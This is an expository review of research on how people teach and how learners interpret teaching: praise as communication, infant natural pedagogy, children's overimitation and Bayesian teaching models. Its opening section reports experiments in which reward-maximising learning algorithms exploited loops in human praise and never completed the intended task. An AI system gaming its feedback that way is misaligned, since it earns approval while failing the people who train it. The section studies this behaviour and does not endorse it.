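A learner can also take praise at face value, treating each reward as something to collect and choosing whatever earns the most. *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a dog whose owner wants him to follow a path to the house and stay out of the flowerbeds. She gives him a biscuit for each step in the right direction. He learns the route if he understands the biscuits as a message about what to do, but if he just wants biscuits, he learns to walk back and forth along the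 path and never goes inside.

Suppose the house is four steps away, each step forward earns one biscuit, and a day lasts at most ten steps. A dog who walks straight in gets four biscuits. One who goes three steps forward, steps back and forward again three times, and only then goes in gets seven. If the owner also scolds him for each step back, and he minds this half as much as he likes a biscuit, the detour is still worth 5.5. In general, a loop pays if

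f₀ + γf₁ + γ²f₂ + … + γⁿfₙ > 0

where the f's are the rewards and punishments around the loop, and γ makes later ones count for less. The owner can prevent this by rewarding only the arrival, or by punishing steps back heavily enough to cancel the biscuits.

A learner that reads praise as a message works out which behaviour the teacher has in mind:

P(target behaviour | feedback) ∝ Π P(feedback | action, target behaviour) × P(target behaviour)

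The learner expects rewards for correct actions and punishments for wrong ones. Once it has learned that a step forward is correct, it gains nothing by repeating the step for another reward.

Ho and colleagues first showed 39 people 24 virtual dogs, each taking one step on a three-by-three grid. People responded on a scale from a mild shock through scolding, doing nothing and praise to a few treats. They also said which combinations of treats and punishments they thought a dog would accept. The researchers used these answers to check whether, by each person's own judgement, a dog would gain overall from walking in a loop. Thirty-six of the 39 people created at least one loop that a dog would gain from. Results were similar when the scale offered only physical rewards and punishments (36 of 40 people) or only spoken ones (35 of 40).

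Ho and colleagues tested whether people start with generous praise and withdraw it once the learner improves. They had people train a single dog that improved over several days regardless of their feedback. Praise for steps along the path declined but didn't disappear. After two perfect days, a six-step loop through the flowerbeds still earned a positive total reward on average. After seven perfect days, the total was no longer distinguishable from zero, though people were still rewarding steps along the path.

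In the final set of experiments, people's feedback actually trained the learner. Three groups of 180 people taught either dogs or children, each controlled by one of six algorithms. Four algorithms maximised rewards and two treated them as messages. All six could learn the task from simulated teachers that rewarded arrival at the house and punished steps backwards or into the garden, but human teachers were much more successful with the two that treated rewards as messages. In the first group, people taught every kind of learner to stay on the path, but the reward-maximising ones kept collecting praise there instead of entering the house. People did not respond by praising these learners less, and even gave slightly more praise to the ones that planned ahead, which were the best at exploiting it.

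This is strong evidence against treating human praise as a reward to maximise, because people kept producing the loops even as learners exploited those loops in front of them. People being punished seem to view punishment similarly. Sarin, Ho and colleagues (2021), in *Punishment is Organized around Principles of Communicative Inference*, found that people expect a harmless punishment that conveys a message to work as well as a harmful one.

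A learner still has to work out what the teacher means. In the first experiment, 15 people rewarded correct steps and punished wrong ones, as the message-reading algorithm assumes. Another 16 rewarded any step onto the path, even in the wrong direction, and punished steps into the garden. They seem to have meant that the path was allowed. A learner that takes every reward to mean "that was the right move" would misunderstand them, although the message-reading algorithms performed well enough with the people who trained them.

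### Comparisons chosen by a teacher

Robots also learn from comparisons, in which a person says which of two outcomes she prefers. Usually the robot chooses the pair, but Mirenzi and Admoni (2027), in *ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning*, let the teacher choose it. A robot that doesn't know the answer to its own question gains at most one bit of information on average, equivalent to ruling out half of the possibilities. A teacher who knows the answer can pick a pair that rules out three-quarters of them, which is two bits. In simulations, a teacher who always knew what the robot believed needed about half as many rounds as a robot that asked its own questions.

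The advantage shrinks if the teacher's idea of what the robot knows is out of date. For example, if one family member teaches a robot where the forks go and another later corrects where it puts the mugs, the first may waste her next lesson on the mugs. When four simulated teachers took turns, the number of rounds needed per feature the robot had to learn about rose from about 0.8 to 1.1.

In Mirenzi and Admoni's solution, the robot begins each of the teacher's turns with its own comparison, showing something it has already learned. It can choose a comparison that summarises its overall belief or one that best corrects the teacher's understanding of the robot. In simulations, corrections reduced the number of rounds to about 0.95 per feature, while summaries helped little when there were many features.

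The effects were smaller with real people. In one study, 101 participants each took turns with a simulated partner to teach a robot where to put a fork, a knife and a cup, without seeing the partner's lessons. The robot's final beliefs were closer to the truth with corrections than with summaries or no statements, by 0.24 and 0.30 standard deviations respectively. Corrections also made the participants' own lessons more useful than no statements did, but not significantly more useful than summaries did.

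The robot in this study interprets the comparisons literally. It rules out whatever contradicts the teacher's answer and infers nothing from her choice of that pair over others. It still benefits from her choice of pair, as the standard algorithm did from demonstrations on the coloured tiles. A pedagogic robot might learn more from a teacher who knew what it believed. But if she taught it about the mugs again because she had missed Thursday's lesson, the robot might conclude that it had put them in the wrong place.

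## Infants who are addressed and infants who only watch

In most of the experiments so far, an experimenter told people whether someone was teaching them. Babies have to work it out from ostensive cues, signals such as eye contact or their own name that show someone is addressing them. In *Natural pedagogy*, Csibra and Gergely (2009) argue that infants have an evolved tendency to treat these cues as the start of a lesson. If so, a baby will interpret the same action differently depending on whether the adult addressed her first.

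### The forehead and the lamp

The best-known evidence comes from a 1988 study by the psychologist Andrew Meltzoff, in which 14-month-olds watched an adult lean forward and light up a box by touching it with his forehead. A week later, about two-thirds of them did the same, although using a hand would have been easier.

In 2002 Gergely and two colleagues repeated this with a blanket. The adult pretended to be cold and wrapped the blanket round her shoulders. For 13 infants she let it hang and put her free hands on the table, and nine of them (69%) later copied the head action. For 14 others she held the blanket closed with both hands, and three of them (21%) copied her.

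Gergely and his colleagues first explained this by proposing that infants judge whether an action is sensible. An adult whose hands are full has a good reason to use her head instead of her hands, but that reason doesn't apply to a baby whose hands are free. If the adult's hands are also free and she still uses her head, infants infer that doing so has some advantage. In *Beyond rational imitation*, Király, Csibra and Gergely (2013) object to this explanation, though two of them had helped to propose it. They argue that it treats both copying and not copying as signs that infants expect sensible actions, so no result could count against it.

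They therefore repeated the experiment with 69 infants and varied whether the adult addressed them. She called about half of them by name and made eye contact between her three head touches. The others were playing with a parent two metres away when she came in. She got their attention with a buzzer and didn't look at them or speak to them. Ten minutes later, each infant could play with the lamp.

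| Infants who copied the head action | Adult's hands free | Adult's hands occupied |
|---|---|---|
| Adult addressed the infant | 11 of 17 | 4 of 17 |
| Infant only watched | 5 of 17 | 8 of 18 |

When the adult addressed the infants, they were more likely to copy her if her hands were free than if they were occupied, as in the 2002 study. When she ignored the infants, they were no more likely to copy her if her hands were free. This interaction was statistically significant (p = 0.012). The paper also reports p = 0.018 for the top row, but that value is one-tailed, and a two-tailed test on the same counts gives 0.037.

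Király and colleagues' conclusion that infants copied the odd action only after a communicative demonstration is too strong. Thirteen of the 35 infants who only watched also used their heads, compared with 15 of the 34 whom the adult addressed. Even when the adult's hands were free, the difference between the addressed infants (11 of 17) and those who only watched (5 of 17) falls short of significance in a two-tailed test (p = 0.08). The experiment is better evidence that addressing infants changes how they interpret the adult's free hands than that infants can't learn an odd action by watching.

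### How an odd action becomes a message

Jacob (2009), in *The scope of natural pedagogy theory (I)*, explains why the adult's attention should matter. An infant whom an adult addresses assumes that the adult wants to convey something new, and looks for what is new to her in the action. If she has seen that the adult's hands are full, she concludes that the adult used the head because the hands were unavailable, and that the new information is that touching the lamp turns it on. If the adult's hands are free, she takes the new information to be that one touches the lamp with the head.

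Csibra and Gergely describe a similar inference in toddlers. If an adult makes a toy mouse hop across a table into a house, toddlers usually just put the mouse in the house. If the adult first tells them that the mouse lives there, they copy the hopping more often. They already know where the mouse is going, so they infer that the adult wants to show them the hopping.

The same idea can be put in the terms of the grass example. Suppose an infant starts with a probability of 1/5 that the lamp has to be lit with the head. If it does, an adult always uses her head. If it doesn't, an adult with free hands and no audience in mind might still use her head one time in four, on a whim. A teacher would do so only one time in twenty, because it would mislead her pupil. After one head touch, the infant's belief that the head matters is

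only watching: (1/5) / (1/5 + 4/5 × 1/4) = 1/2
addressed: (1/5) / (1/5 + 4/5 × 1/20) = 5/6

If the adult's hands are occupied, she uses her head whether or not it matters, so the belief stays at 1/5 in both cases. With these numbers, infants who only watch should still copy somewhat more when the adult's hands are free. Király and colleagues found no sign of this difference, but with groups of 17 and 18 infants, they could have missed it.

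Their own account is less about probabilities. They point out that much of what a child has to learn is opaque to her. For example, eating with cutlery is harder than eating with your hands, and a child can't work out why anyone would bother. They think that when an adult addresses infants, the infants stop requiring the adult's action to be efficient and accept "use your head" as part of how to operate the lamp.

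The infants seem to have learned to use their heads rather than to make a particular movement. All of them used their hands first. Of the 28 who went on to use their heads, only three began with the forehead, while others used their mouth, nose or cheek, or just leaned close. In a second experiment, the adult addressed the infants but stopped just short of the lamp, so it didn't light up, and only one infant in 14 copied her. Eye contact and a friendly voice are evidently not enough if the action has no visible purpose.

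The second experiment also dealt with a weakness in the first, where the adult had stayed in the room during the test only if she had addressed the infant, so infants might have copied her to please her. When infants in the second experiment came back a week after an ordinary demonstration, 9 of 13 used their heads with the adult present and 9 of 18 did so without her, a difference that was not significant.

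In *Rethinking ‘Rational Imitation’ in 14-Month-Old Infants*, Beisert, Zmyj and colleagues (2012) suggest a simpler explanation for the 2002 result. Seeing someone clutch a blanket may distract infants from what she does with her head. According to a Max-Planck-Gesellschaft press release, the researchers gave infants five minutes to get used to the blanket, and about 70% then copied the head action even though the adult's hands were occupied.

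Distraction doesn't easily explain why free hands mattered only when the adult addressed the infants, since the blanket was the same and they watched her for about as long either way. But the 70% figure also fits poorly with Király and colleagues' view that occupied hands give infants a reason not to copy. *Thirteen- to Sixteen-Months Old Infants Are Able to Imitate a Novel Act* (2017) also casts doubt on the well-known original difference, reporting that infants copied from memory but showed no evidence of rational inference.

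### What infants expect from someone who addresses them

Csibra and Gergely's theory covers much more than the lamp. They make three claims about infants:

1. They are sensitive to ostensive cues.
2. When someone gives these cues, they expect her to refer to something.
3. They expect what she conveys about it to be general, and so to apply beyond the object in front of them.

In several studies, newborns preferred faces that looked straight at them, and preferred the sing-song speech adults use with babies to ordinary speech. In another experiment, 8-month-olds saw someone on a screen greet them and then look behind a barrier. The infants' own looking suggested that they expected an object there.

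The third claim, which sets the theory apart from other accounts of communication, is that infants can learn about a whole kind of object from one demonstration. If you show someone how to open a milk carton, she learns how to open other cartons of that kind, and Csibra and Gergely believe that infants take demonstrations the same way. In an experiment they cite, 9-month-olds saw an adult either point out an object to them or reach for it without communicating. A screen then hid the object for five seconds. After pointing, infants noticed if the object had changed but not if it had moved, and after reaching the reverse was true. This fits the claim, because an object's appearance helps you recognise others of its kind and its location doesn't.

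An infant who expects a general lesson can also go wrong. In a classic hiding game, an adult repeatedly hides a toy under container A and then, in full view, hides it under container B. Many infants go on searching under A. Jacob describes a 2008 experiment in which 86% of 10-month-olds made this mistake when the adult looked at them, smiled and talked to them. Only 43% did so when the adult ignored them, and 36% when a curtain concealed her. Csibra and Gergely suggest that infants take the hiding as a lesson about where such toys belong, when the adult only means to play a game. This would be the same mistake that a pedagogic robot makes with a literal human. (An infant who is watching a smiling adult may also just pay less attention to the toy.)

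### The magnetic block

*Pedagogical Cues Influence Children's Inductive Inference and Exploratory Play* (Butler and Markman, 2010) tested the claim about generality with 3- and 4-year-olds. An experimenter taught each child that a small block was called a "blicket". Later, while tidying up, he either said "Look, watch this!" and deliberately placed the block on some paperclips, or seemed to drop it on them by accident and said "Oops!" Either way, the block came up with paperclips stuck to it. He then put out ten more blickets, which looked identical but weren't magnetic, and left the child to play for a minute.

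A child who thinks that all blickets are magnetic should be surprised when one doesn't pick up paperclips, and should keep trying. The 4-year-olds tried an average of 9.3 times after the deliberate demonstration and 2.9 times after the accident. Half of the sixteen 3-year-olds tried after the demonstration and none of the sixteen did after the accident.

"Oops!" might have made the magnetism seem like a bad thing, so Butler and Markman repeated the experiment with 64 other children. This time the experimenter exclaimed "Wow!" in both conditions and picked up about the same number of paperclips in each. The 4-year-olds tried 7.6 times on average after the demonstration and 2.8 times after the accident. Among the 3-year-olds, 12 of 16 tried after the demonstration and 5 of 16 after the accident.

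These experiments can't separate teaching from acting on purpose, as Butler and Markman acknowledge, because the experimenter either did both or did neither. Butler (2012), in *Preschoolers' use of communicative cues to guide inductive inference*, reports six experiments with 312 preschoolers that added an action that was intentional but not for the child's benefit. How the evidence was produced strongly affected how far children generalised it. However, when Butler and Markman compared intentional and communicative demonstrations of the magnet, 3-year-olds generalised equally after both. At that age, an intentional action may be enough. This is a problem for the idea that infants already reserve such conclusions for people who address them.

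### Following a gaze without an invitation

Critics have concentrated on the second claim, that ostensive cues lead infants to expect someone to refer to something. Its main support was a 2008 experiment by Atsushi Senju and Csibra, in which 6-month-olds watched a video of an actor turning towards one of two objects. The infants followed the actor's gaze if the actor had first looked at them or spoken to them in infant-directed speech, but not if only a cartoon on the actor's head had kept their attention there.

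In 2014 Szufnarowska and colleagues reported that 6-month-olds also followed the gaze of someone who looked down and shivered before turning to an object, but not if she only looked down first. They concluded that any sufficiently eye-catching action can get infants to follow gaze, and that a central claim of the theory was false.

Csibra, Hernik and colleagues, in *For the record*, replied with a list of objections. Each of the 22 infants had seen every condition, so the effect of eye contact in one trial might have carried over to the next. Infants had looked at the face for less time when there was no cue, and so had more chance to miss the turn. Szufnarowska and colleagues had also overestimated their effects, apparently by using a formula meant for comparing two groups. For eye contact, the correct formula gives an effect size of 0.46, while the other gives 0.94. And they had used one-tailed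 tests. With two-tailed ones, only the results for eye contact remained significant, which was what Senju and Csibra had found. (Király and colleagues, who include Csibra, also relied on a one-tailed test for the top row of their table.)

In *Gaze Following Is Not Dependent on Ostensive Cues*, Gredebäck, Astor and Fawcett (2018) answered the objection about carry-over by showing each condition to a different group of infants, 94 in all. The infants followed gaze both with and without ostensive cues, which are signs that the person wants to communicate. This is good evidence against the strict claim that infants follow gaze only after such a cue. The cues may still make infants more likely to follow gaze, or change what they learn once they have looked.

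### Memory and pointing

The memory experiment with 9-month-olds matters more to natural pedagogy theory than gaze following does. Eye contact might improve learning by making infants more alert, but greater alertness wouldn't explain why they remember what an object looks like and forget where it was. Silverstein (2020) writes in *Evaluating the Replicability and Specificity of Evidence for Natural Pedagogy Theory* that simpler mechanisms can easily explain all the evidence for the theory's most specific claim except this experiment. In 2019, Silverstein and colleagues reported that they had tried twice to replicate it, with fewer possible confounds and a better measure of attention, and had failed both times.

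Eye contact has less consistent effects in other research on infants' memory. *Revisiting the Object-Processing Paradigm in the Study of Gaze Cues* (Michel and Thiele, 2025) reviews two decades of experiments in which an adult looks at an object and researchers then test whether the infant recognises it. In one pair of experiments, eye contact beforehand improved recognition at seven months but made no significant difference at five months. Michel and Thiele warn that such results depend on details such as how long the object stays in view, which may suit one age and not another.

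Tauzin, Srdoc and Mueller (2025), in *What or where?*, found that ostensive cues do affect how infants interpret pointing, but in the opposite direction from the 2008 memory study. An experimenter pointed at one of two soft toys, swapped them while the infant watched, and let the infant choose. An infant who takes the point to be about the toy should choose that toy in its new place. But when the experimenter had made eye contact and used the infant's name, 14-month-olds chose the other toy, now on the side she had pointed to, about 59% of the time, and 61% of the time if she had also named the toy she pointed at. When she wore dark sunglasses, spoke as if to an adult and never used the infant's name, the infants chose at random.

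The infants therefore treated the point as more meaningful when she addressed them, but they took it to be about a place. Tauzin and colleagues suggest that infants use pointing to learn where to look and rely on words to learn what is there. The sunglasses also hid the experimenter's gaze, so the conditions differed in more than whether she addressed the infant. The 72 infants in the analysis were a select group, because another 80 had failed the practice rounds by not choosing the toy she pointed at twice in a row.

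### Prepared for teaching, or good at learning

Heyes (2016), in *Natural Pedagogy and Cultural Pedagogy*, accepts that infants are especially attentive to eye contact and to the way adults speak to them, but doubts that this attentiveness evolved for teaching. In the pictures that researchers showed to newborns, eyes looking straight ahead also made the image more face-like, so the babies may simply have preferred faces. Infants may like the speech adults use with them because it is high-pitched and their hearing matures first for high sounds. An attraction to responsive partners is also not unique to humans. Newly hatched quail, which nobody supposes are looking for a teacher, are more likely to approach a call if it previously came in answer to their own distress calls.

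Heyes argues that evolution gave infants general tendencies to bond with people and learn from them, and that experience turns these into a readiness to be taught. Ostensive cues can help even an infant who doesn't know she is being taught. *The development of social learning* (2024) describes an experiment in which 18-month-olds imitated a sequence of actions better when adults used these cues to mark the breaks in it. The cues may have helped simply by getting the infants to pay attention at the right moments.

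Much of this dispute is about whether infants inherit or acquire their sensitivity to ostensive cues, but a learner could use the cues well either way. Silverstein found evidence that infants learn to follow gaze through reinforcement, because looking where others look repeatedly leads them to something interesting. They could also learn through reinforcement that what an adult does after saying their name and catching their eye is usually meant for them.

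## Puzzle boxes and the copying of useless actions

The infants who leaned their heads on the lamp were copying an action that lit it. By the age of three, children also copy useless actions, even when they can see that the actions are useless. Psychologists call this overimitation. *'Over-imitation'*, a review of 54 studies by Hoehl, Keupp and colleagues, defines it as copying actions that the observer could perceive to be unnecessary for the goal. It could be the mistake that a pedagogic learner makes with a literal human, as when a child takes someone's idle tap on a box as part of a lesson. It could also be a reasonable precaution for someone who doesn't know how boxes work.

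### Chimpanzees and children with the same box

Horner and Whiten (2005) started this research with an experiment reported in *Causal knowledge and imitation/emulation switching in chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) and children (Homo sapiens)*. They built two boxes that were identical except that one was opaque and the other clear. Each had a hole in the top behind a bolt and another in the front behind a small door. The front hole led to a reward, and the top hole led only to a barrier. An adult knocked on the bolt, removed it and pushed a stick into the top hole, then opened the door and used the stick to pull out the reward. An observer could see the stick hit the barrier in the clear box, but couldn't tell with the opaque box that the first half of the demonstration was pointless.

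Twelve young chimpanzees at a sanctuary in Uganda and 16 children aged three and four saw three demonstrations before their first try and one more before each of the next two. Half of each group started with the opaque box and half with the clear one. The table gives the median share of stick insertions that went into the useless hole.

| | First box | Second box |
|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzees, opaque then clear | 59% | 6% |
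| Chimpanzees, clear then opaque | 0% | 8% |
| Children, opaque then clear | 71% | 80% |
| Children, clear then opaque | 75% | 80% |

The chimpanzees copied the useless step only if they had never seen inside the box, but the children copied it every time. In a pilot, other children had told the experimenter that the game was about copying her. So in the main experiment she told the children to do whatever they thought necessary and left the room, but they still copied her.

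Horner and Whiten doubt that the children understood the box less well than the chimpanzees did, since other studies had found that children of this age can pick out irrelevant steps. They suggest that children pay more attention to what a person does and chimpanzees to the result, and that children may have copied the irrelevant step because it looked deliberate. In an earlier study by other researchers, 3-year-olds left out a mistaken step when the adult followed it with "Oops". The comparison between species isn't quite even, though, because the adult was human, like the children.

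### The feather and the jar

In *The hidden structure of overimitation*, Lyons, Young and Keil (2007) tried hard to stop children from copying unnecessary actions. They first trained 63 children aged three to five to notice such actions. An experimenter took a toy dinosaur out of a series of familiar containers, adding an unnecessary step for nearly all of them, such as tapping a plastic jar with a feather before unscrewing the lid. He then asked the children which actions were necessary and which were "silly", praised correct answers and corrected wrong ones.

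Straight afterwards he took a toy turtle out of an unfamiliar, mostly transparent object, again including a pointless step, such as pulling out a bolt that held nothing shut. He told the child to get the turtle out "however you want" and left the room. Each child tried two of three such objects. Another 62 children had the same training but saw no demonstration of the new objects.

Lyons and colleagues compared children who saw a demonstration with children who didn't. The odds ratios for using the unnecessary mechanism were 147 for an object called the Puzzle Box, 21.9 for the Cage and 5.1 for the Dome. These and their other statistics imply that about 95% of the children who saw the demonstration used the mechanism on the Puzzle Box, compared with about 10% of those who didn't. The rates were about 50% and 5% for the Cage, and about 50% and 20% for the Dome. Since few children used the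 mechanisms without a demonstration, the objects weren't too hard for them to understand. Children who had done best in training copied as often as the rest.

Next, the experimenter pretended that the study was over. While hurrying to prepare for another child, he asked each participant to check whether his assistant had put the turtles back. Children who had been copying only to play along now had a reason to be quick. Copying did not fall significantly on the Cage or the Dome, but on the Puzzle Box it fell to about half of children, still four times the rate among those who had seen no demonstration.

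Finally, Lyons and colleagues warned 29 new children that the experimenter might do something "silly and extra, just like the feather", and told them to do only what they had to. The children did not copy significantly less. But they were split between two objects, and the comparison for the Puzzle Box gives a p-value of about 0.10, so the warning may have had a moderate effect that the experiment was too small to detect.

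Their explanation is that children automatically treat an adult's deliberate actions on an unfamiliar object as causes of the result. Most tools and machines hide how they work, so this is usually a quick way to learn about them. When the adult does something pointless, the child wrongly believes the step is necessary, so she can't leave it out. Her belief seems to be about what has to happen to the object rather than the adult's exact movements. In one version of the Cage demonstration, the adult turned a basket by an awkward handle, and 78% of the children who copied the turn found an easier way to do it.

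A false causal belief should have limits where an urge to copy might not. Lyons and colleagues tested this with the Igloo, an object in two halves. The adult did something pointless to one half and took the turtle out of the other. If a connector joined the halves, the odds that a child copied the pointless step were 5.3 times as high as if there was a visible gap between them (p = 0.04). Even babies are surprised when one object appears to move another without touching it, and children apparently refused to believe in a cause that acted across a gap. This is the best evidence for the false-belief account. In 2011 Lyons and other colleagues reported that children went on copying in a race, when it slowed them down, but that the effect depended on the extra action looking intentional. (Children in a race may also think that the extra step is one of its rules.)

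False beliefs about causes can't explain all overimitation. *The Social Modulation of Imitation Fidelity in School-Age Children* used familiar objects that leave little room for such mistakes. Even so, 62% of the children copied a useless action at least once, and older children did so more often. Afterwards, children who had copied an action rated it as sillier than did those who had left it out.

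### Rules and company

People do many things that have no physical effect because convention calls for them. A chess player who says "check" doesn't believe that the word moves the king, and she won't say it while putting the pieces away. If children treat a useless step as a rule of this kind, they should follow it in the activity where they learned it and drop it elsewhere. Children who falsely believe that the step is causally necessary should perform it wherever they use the object.

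Keupp, Behne and Rakoczy (2015) found that children copied useless actions more often in the same context as the demonstration than in a different one, as we would expect if they were following rules. In a second study, children watched a puppet leave the useless actions out, and criticised it less often if it was acting in a different context. The criticism is important evidence because a child who is copying only to please an adult has no reason to mind what a puppet does. In related work, children copied less when the extra step would destroy something valuable that belonged to someone else, which also counts against the idea that the copying is automatic.

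Children may instead copy to be liked or to be more like someone. Marsh (2019) cites several studies in which children copied more when the situation mattered more to them socially. The most informative test of this idea is *Evidence for a dual-process account of over-imitation*, in which children watched either a kind or an unkind person. At first they copied both equally, and they copied the kind person more only after they knew that the task had more than one solution. So liking someone may affect which of two known methods a child uses without being why the child first copied the useless step.

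The wish to affiliate also doesn't easily explain why people copy someone they have no contact with. *Social Learning in the Real-World* reports high rates of copying among children and adults who didn't know they were in an experiment and didn't interact with the person they copied. Concordia University's *Overimitation begins in infancy but is not yet linked to in-group preference* summarises a recent study that found no relation in infants between copying useless actions and preferring members of their own group. The researchers suspect that such a link develops later.

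### An adult who knows and an adult who doesn't

The remaining explanation is that children copy because they think someone is teaching them. *Children's Imitation of Causal Action Sequences* (Buchsbaum, Gopnik and colleagues, 2011) tested this by showing children the same actions performed by an adult who claimed to know how a toy worked and by one who claimed not to. Shafto was one of the researchers, and their model extends the theory from the rectangle game.

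In their experiments an adult does three things to a toy, such as knocking on it, stretching it and rolling it, and the toy then plays music. Call the sequence ABC. The music might depend on all three actions, on the last two (BC) or on the last one (C). A hypothesis in the model is a set of sequences, each of which always produces the music. Before seeing any evidence, the child gives each sequence a probability of belonging to the set:

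P(sequence of n actions is a cause) = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p) × exp(−b(n − 2)))

A small p means the child expects few different ways to make the music. A positive b means she expects longer sequences to be causes more often than shorter ones, because adults don't usually waste actions. The values that best fitted the children's behaviour were p = 0.1 and b = 1.4, which give a single action a 3% chance of being a cause, a pair 10% and a triplet 31%.

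The child then rules out every hypothesis that conflicts with what she sees. She picks one of the remaining hypotheses in proportion to its probability and tries one of its sequences at random. If ABC and DBC both produce music, the model predicts that she will try BC 34% of the time, ABC and DBC 28% of the time each, and C 9% of the time, although she has never seen anyone do BC or C alone. If DBC instead fails to produce music, ABC is the only sequence left for her to try.

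To include teaching, Buchsbaum and colleagues add the probability that the adult would have chosen these actions. A simplified case shows the effect. Suppose the child gives even odds to "all three actions are needed" and "the last two are enough", and the adult performs all three. An adult who is just trying out triplets would do that either way, so the child stays at 1/2. A teacher who shows only sequences that work has a choice if two actions are enough. The short sequence would make a literal learner certain of the truth, while the long one would leave it at 1/2, so a Bayesian teacher shows the long one only a third of the time. If she shows it, the child's belief that all three actions are needed rises to

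1 / (1 + 1/3) = 3/4

Eighty-one children, mostly aged three to five, saw an adult who said she hadn't played with the toy yet and suggested trying some things. She performed five triplets, twice each, and acted pleased or disappointed at the results. Another 27 children saw an adult who said, "I'm going to show you how it works." Each child then had a turn. (The toy really played by remote control.)

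| What the adult claimed | Sequences that produced music | Whole triplet | Last two actions | Last action | Something else |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Only ABC | 20 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Ignorance | Only those ending in BC | 10 | 7 | 0 | 10 |
| Ignorance | All | 8 | 0 | 8 | 11 |
| Knowledge | Only those ending in BC | 14 | 0 | 0 | 13 |

In the first three rows, children leave out actions when the evidence suggests those actions are unnecessary. These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that children automatically see everything an adult does as a cause.

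The second and fourth rows show the effect of teaching. After watching the same actions and results, seven of 27 children shortened the sequence when the adult was ignorant, and none did when she was teaching. Among children who copied either a whole working triplet or just its last two actions, the share who copied the whole triplet rose from 10 of 17 to 14 of 14 (p < 0.01). The rise from 10 to 14 out of all 27 is not significant alone, so there is better evidence that children avoided shortening a teacher's demonstration than that more of them copied the whole triplet.

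The adult in the fourth row both claimed to know about the toy and offered to teach, so the experiment can't show which mattered. Buchsbaum and colleagues also ran her condition later and compared it with a group from the first experiment. Their model's predictions, using the settings from the first experiment, correlated with the children's choices at 0.99, but this figure was based on only a handful of proportions and excluded the children who did something else.

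In the first row, 20 of 27 children copied all three actions of an adult who had just told them that she had no idea how the toy worked. Children will therefore copy a whole sequence without expecting a lesson, although expecting one can make them copy more completely.

Studies of older children and adults give the teaching account some further support. In *The interaction of social and perceivable causal factors in shaping ‘over-imitation’*, children learned that someone else had taught one of two demonstrators how to open a box. This increased copying of her less efficient method, but only at ages six and seven. *Investigating the Mechanisms of Cultural Acquisition* reports that adults overimitated even when it could cost them money, but that fewer than half did so when they believed the demonstrator was another participant. This may be because a fellow participant did not seem to be teaching,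 or because she did not seem to be an expert.

*Children, but not capuchins, rationally integrate social and physical information* (Buchsbaum, Tecwyn and colleagues, 2025) compared 39 children with 21 capuchin monkeys. The study varied how plausibly the first of two actions helped to produce a reward, and what the demonstrator seemed to intend. Plausibility and communicative cues both affected copying in both species. Comparisons with several Bayesian models suggested that only the children may have taken the cues as a sign of teaching. Eye contact could affect a monkey's copying just by making it watch more closely.

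### When copying is a good bet

It can make sense for a child to copy a step even if she doesn't believe it is necessary. Suppose that tapping a box takes two seconds, and that leaving out a necessary tap wastes 40 seconds because she has to start again. She should tap if she thinks there is more than a 5% chance that the tap is necessary. Suppose also that adults always tap when it is necessary, and that when it isn't, they tap 10% of the time if they aren't teaching and 2% of the time if they are.

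| Child's belief beforehand that the tap matters | After an adult who isn't teaching | After a teacher |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 17% | 51% |
| 0.2% | 2% | 9% |
| 0.05% | 0.5% | 2.4% |

A child in the top row should copy both adults. Teaching triples her belief but doesn't change what she does. This may be why children in one study cited by Marsh copied irrelevant actions whether or not the adult demonstrated them communicatively. A child in the middle row should copy only the teacher, and a child in the bottom row should copy neither adult. A gap between the halves of the Igloo could move a child from the top row to the bottom one.

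On this view, overimitation is sensible when causes are hidden, and children should do it less as evidence accumulates that the copied step is unnecessary. Evans and colleagues (2018) varied how many of several demonstrators performed an irrelevant action in front of 4- to 6-year-olds. The children did not follow majorities that performed the irrelevant action, whereas inflexible copiers should follow the majority whatever it does. Children should also copy more when they have reason to doubt their own understanding, and *Carry-over effects of tool functionality and previous unsuccessfulness increase overimitation in children* reports that they copied more after failing at a task.

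The bet is a weaker explanation once a child has opened the box without the extra steps. In the last experiment in *Optimizing imitation* (Speidel, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2021), preschoolers saw a video of an efficient way to get a star out of a box with a transparent lid, and copied it. They then saw a longer method with irrelevant steps and copied those too, the older children more than the younger. They didn't need the extra steps to get the star, but the man in the video had said "Look at this!" and "Your turn!", so they may have taken the longer method as a lesson, like the toddlers who copied the toy mouse's hops. But earlier studies that also showed children both methods had mixed results, and in two of them the children kept to the efficient method once they had seen it.

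Speidel and colleagues also found that older children were better at copying a sequence of the same length when its steps were needed, so part of the increase in overimitation with age probably comes from memory. The increase continues into adulthood and also appears outside Western countries, for example among Aka hunter-gatherers in the Congo Basin. *Evidence for a sex effect during overimitation* reports that boys copied irrelevant actions more than girls across the cultures it compared.

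Much of the evidence comes from settings that resemble lessons. Hoehl and colleagues point out that an unfamiliar adult who brings out a strange toy and asks a child to watch will seem to have something to teach, and the child may copy every step to show she was paying attention. They conclude that overimitation is flexible and usually useful, but experiments may exaggerate how often it happens in daily life. *Watch me* (2026) tested 160 German children aged four and five in a laboratory or at home. Telling them "this is how it should be done" affected how much they copied in the laboratory but not at home.

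Copying rates are also hard to compare between experiments. *Overimitation and faithful nonsense imitation of 4- to 7-year-old children* (2025) reports that changes with age depend on the task and on which nonsense action the adult performs. Marin, Richert and Fong (2026), in *Methodological concerns restrict generalizations about children’s overimitation*, add that researchers rarely describe how they played with a child beforehand, and often record only whether she copied an action at all. If an adult taps a box three times, a child who taps it once, casually, can get the same score as a child who carefully taps it three times, though the second child seems much more likely to think she is being taught.

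## The squeaking toy: what children infer from what a teacher omits

Children draw conclusions from what a teacher does, as when they copy a pointless tap, and also from what the teacher leaves out. Suppose someone shows a child that a toy squeaks, then hands it over. A helpful person who knew that the toy also lit up would probably have shown her that too, so she has some reason to think it only squeaks.

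Suppose nine teachers in ten show everything a toy does, while the tenth shows one function and stops. The child starts at even odds on whether this toy does anything besides squeak. After a lesson about the squeak alone, her belief that it does more is

(1/2 × 1/10) / (1/2 × 1/10 + 1/2 × 1) = 1/11

If an adult who has never seen the toy makes it squeak by accident, the child's belief stays at 1/2, because the accident is equally likely whatever the other parts do. It also stays at 1/2 if the teacher always begins with the squeak and has to leave right afterwards, since she has no time to show anything else.

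In *The Double-edged Sword of Pedagogy* (2011), Bonawitz, Shafto and colleagues derived these predictions from the Bayesian teaching equations and tested them on preschoolers. They note that a child may already think extra functions are rare. This belief could also stop her from looking for them after an accidental demonstration, but the accident gives her no new reason to doubt that they exist.

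### One lesson about a toy with four functions

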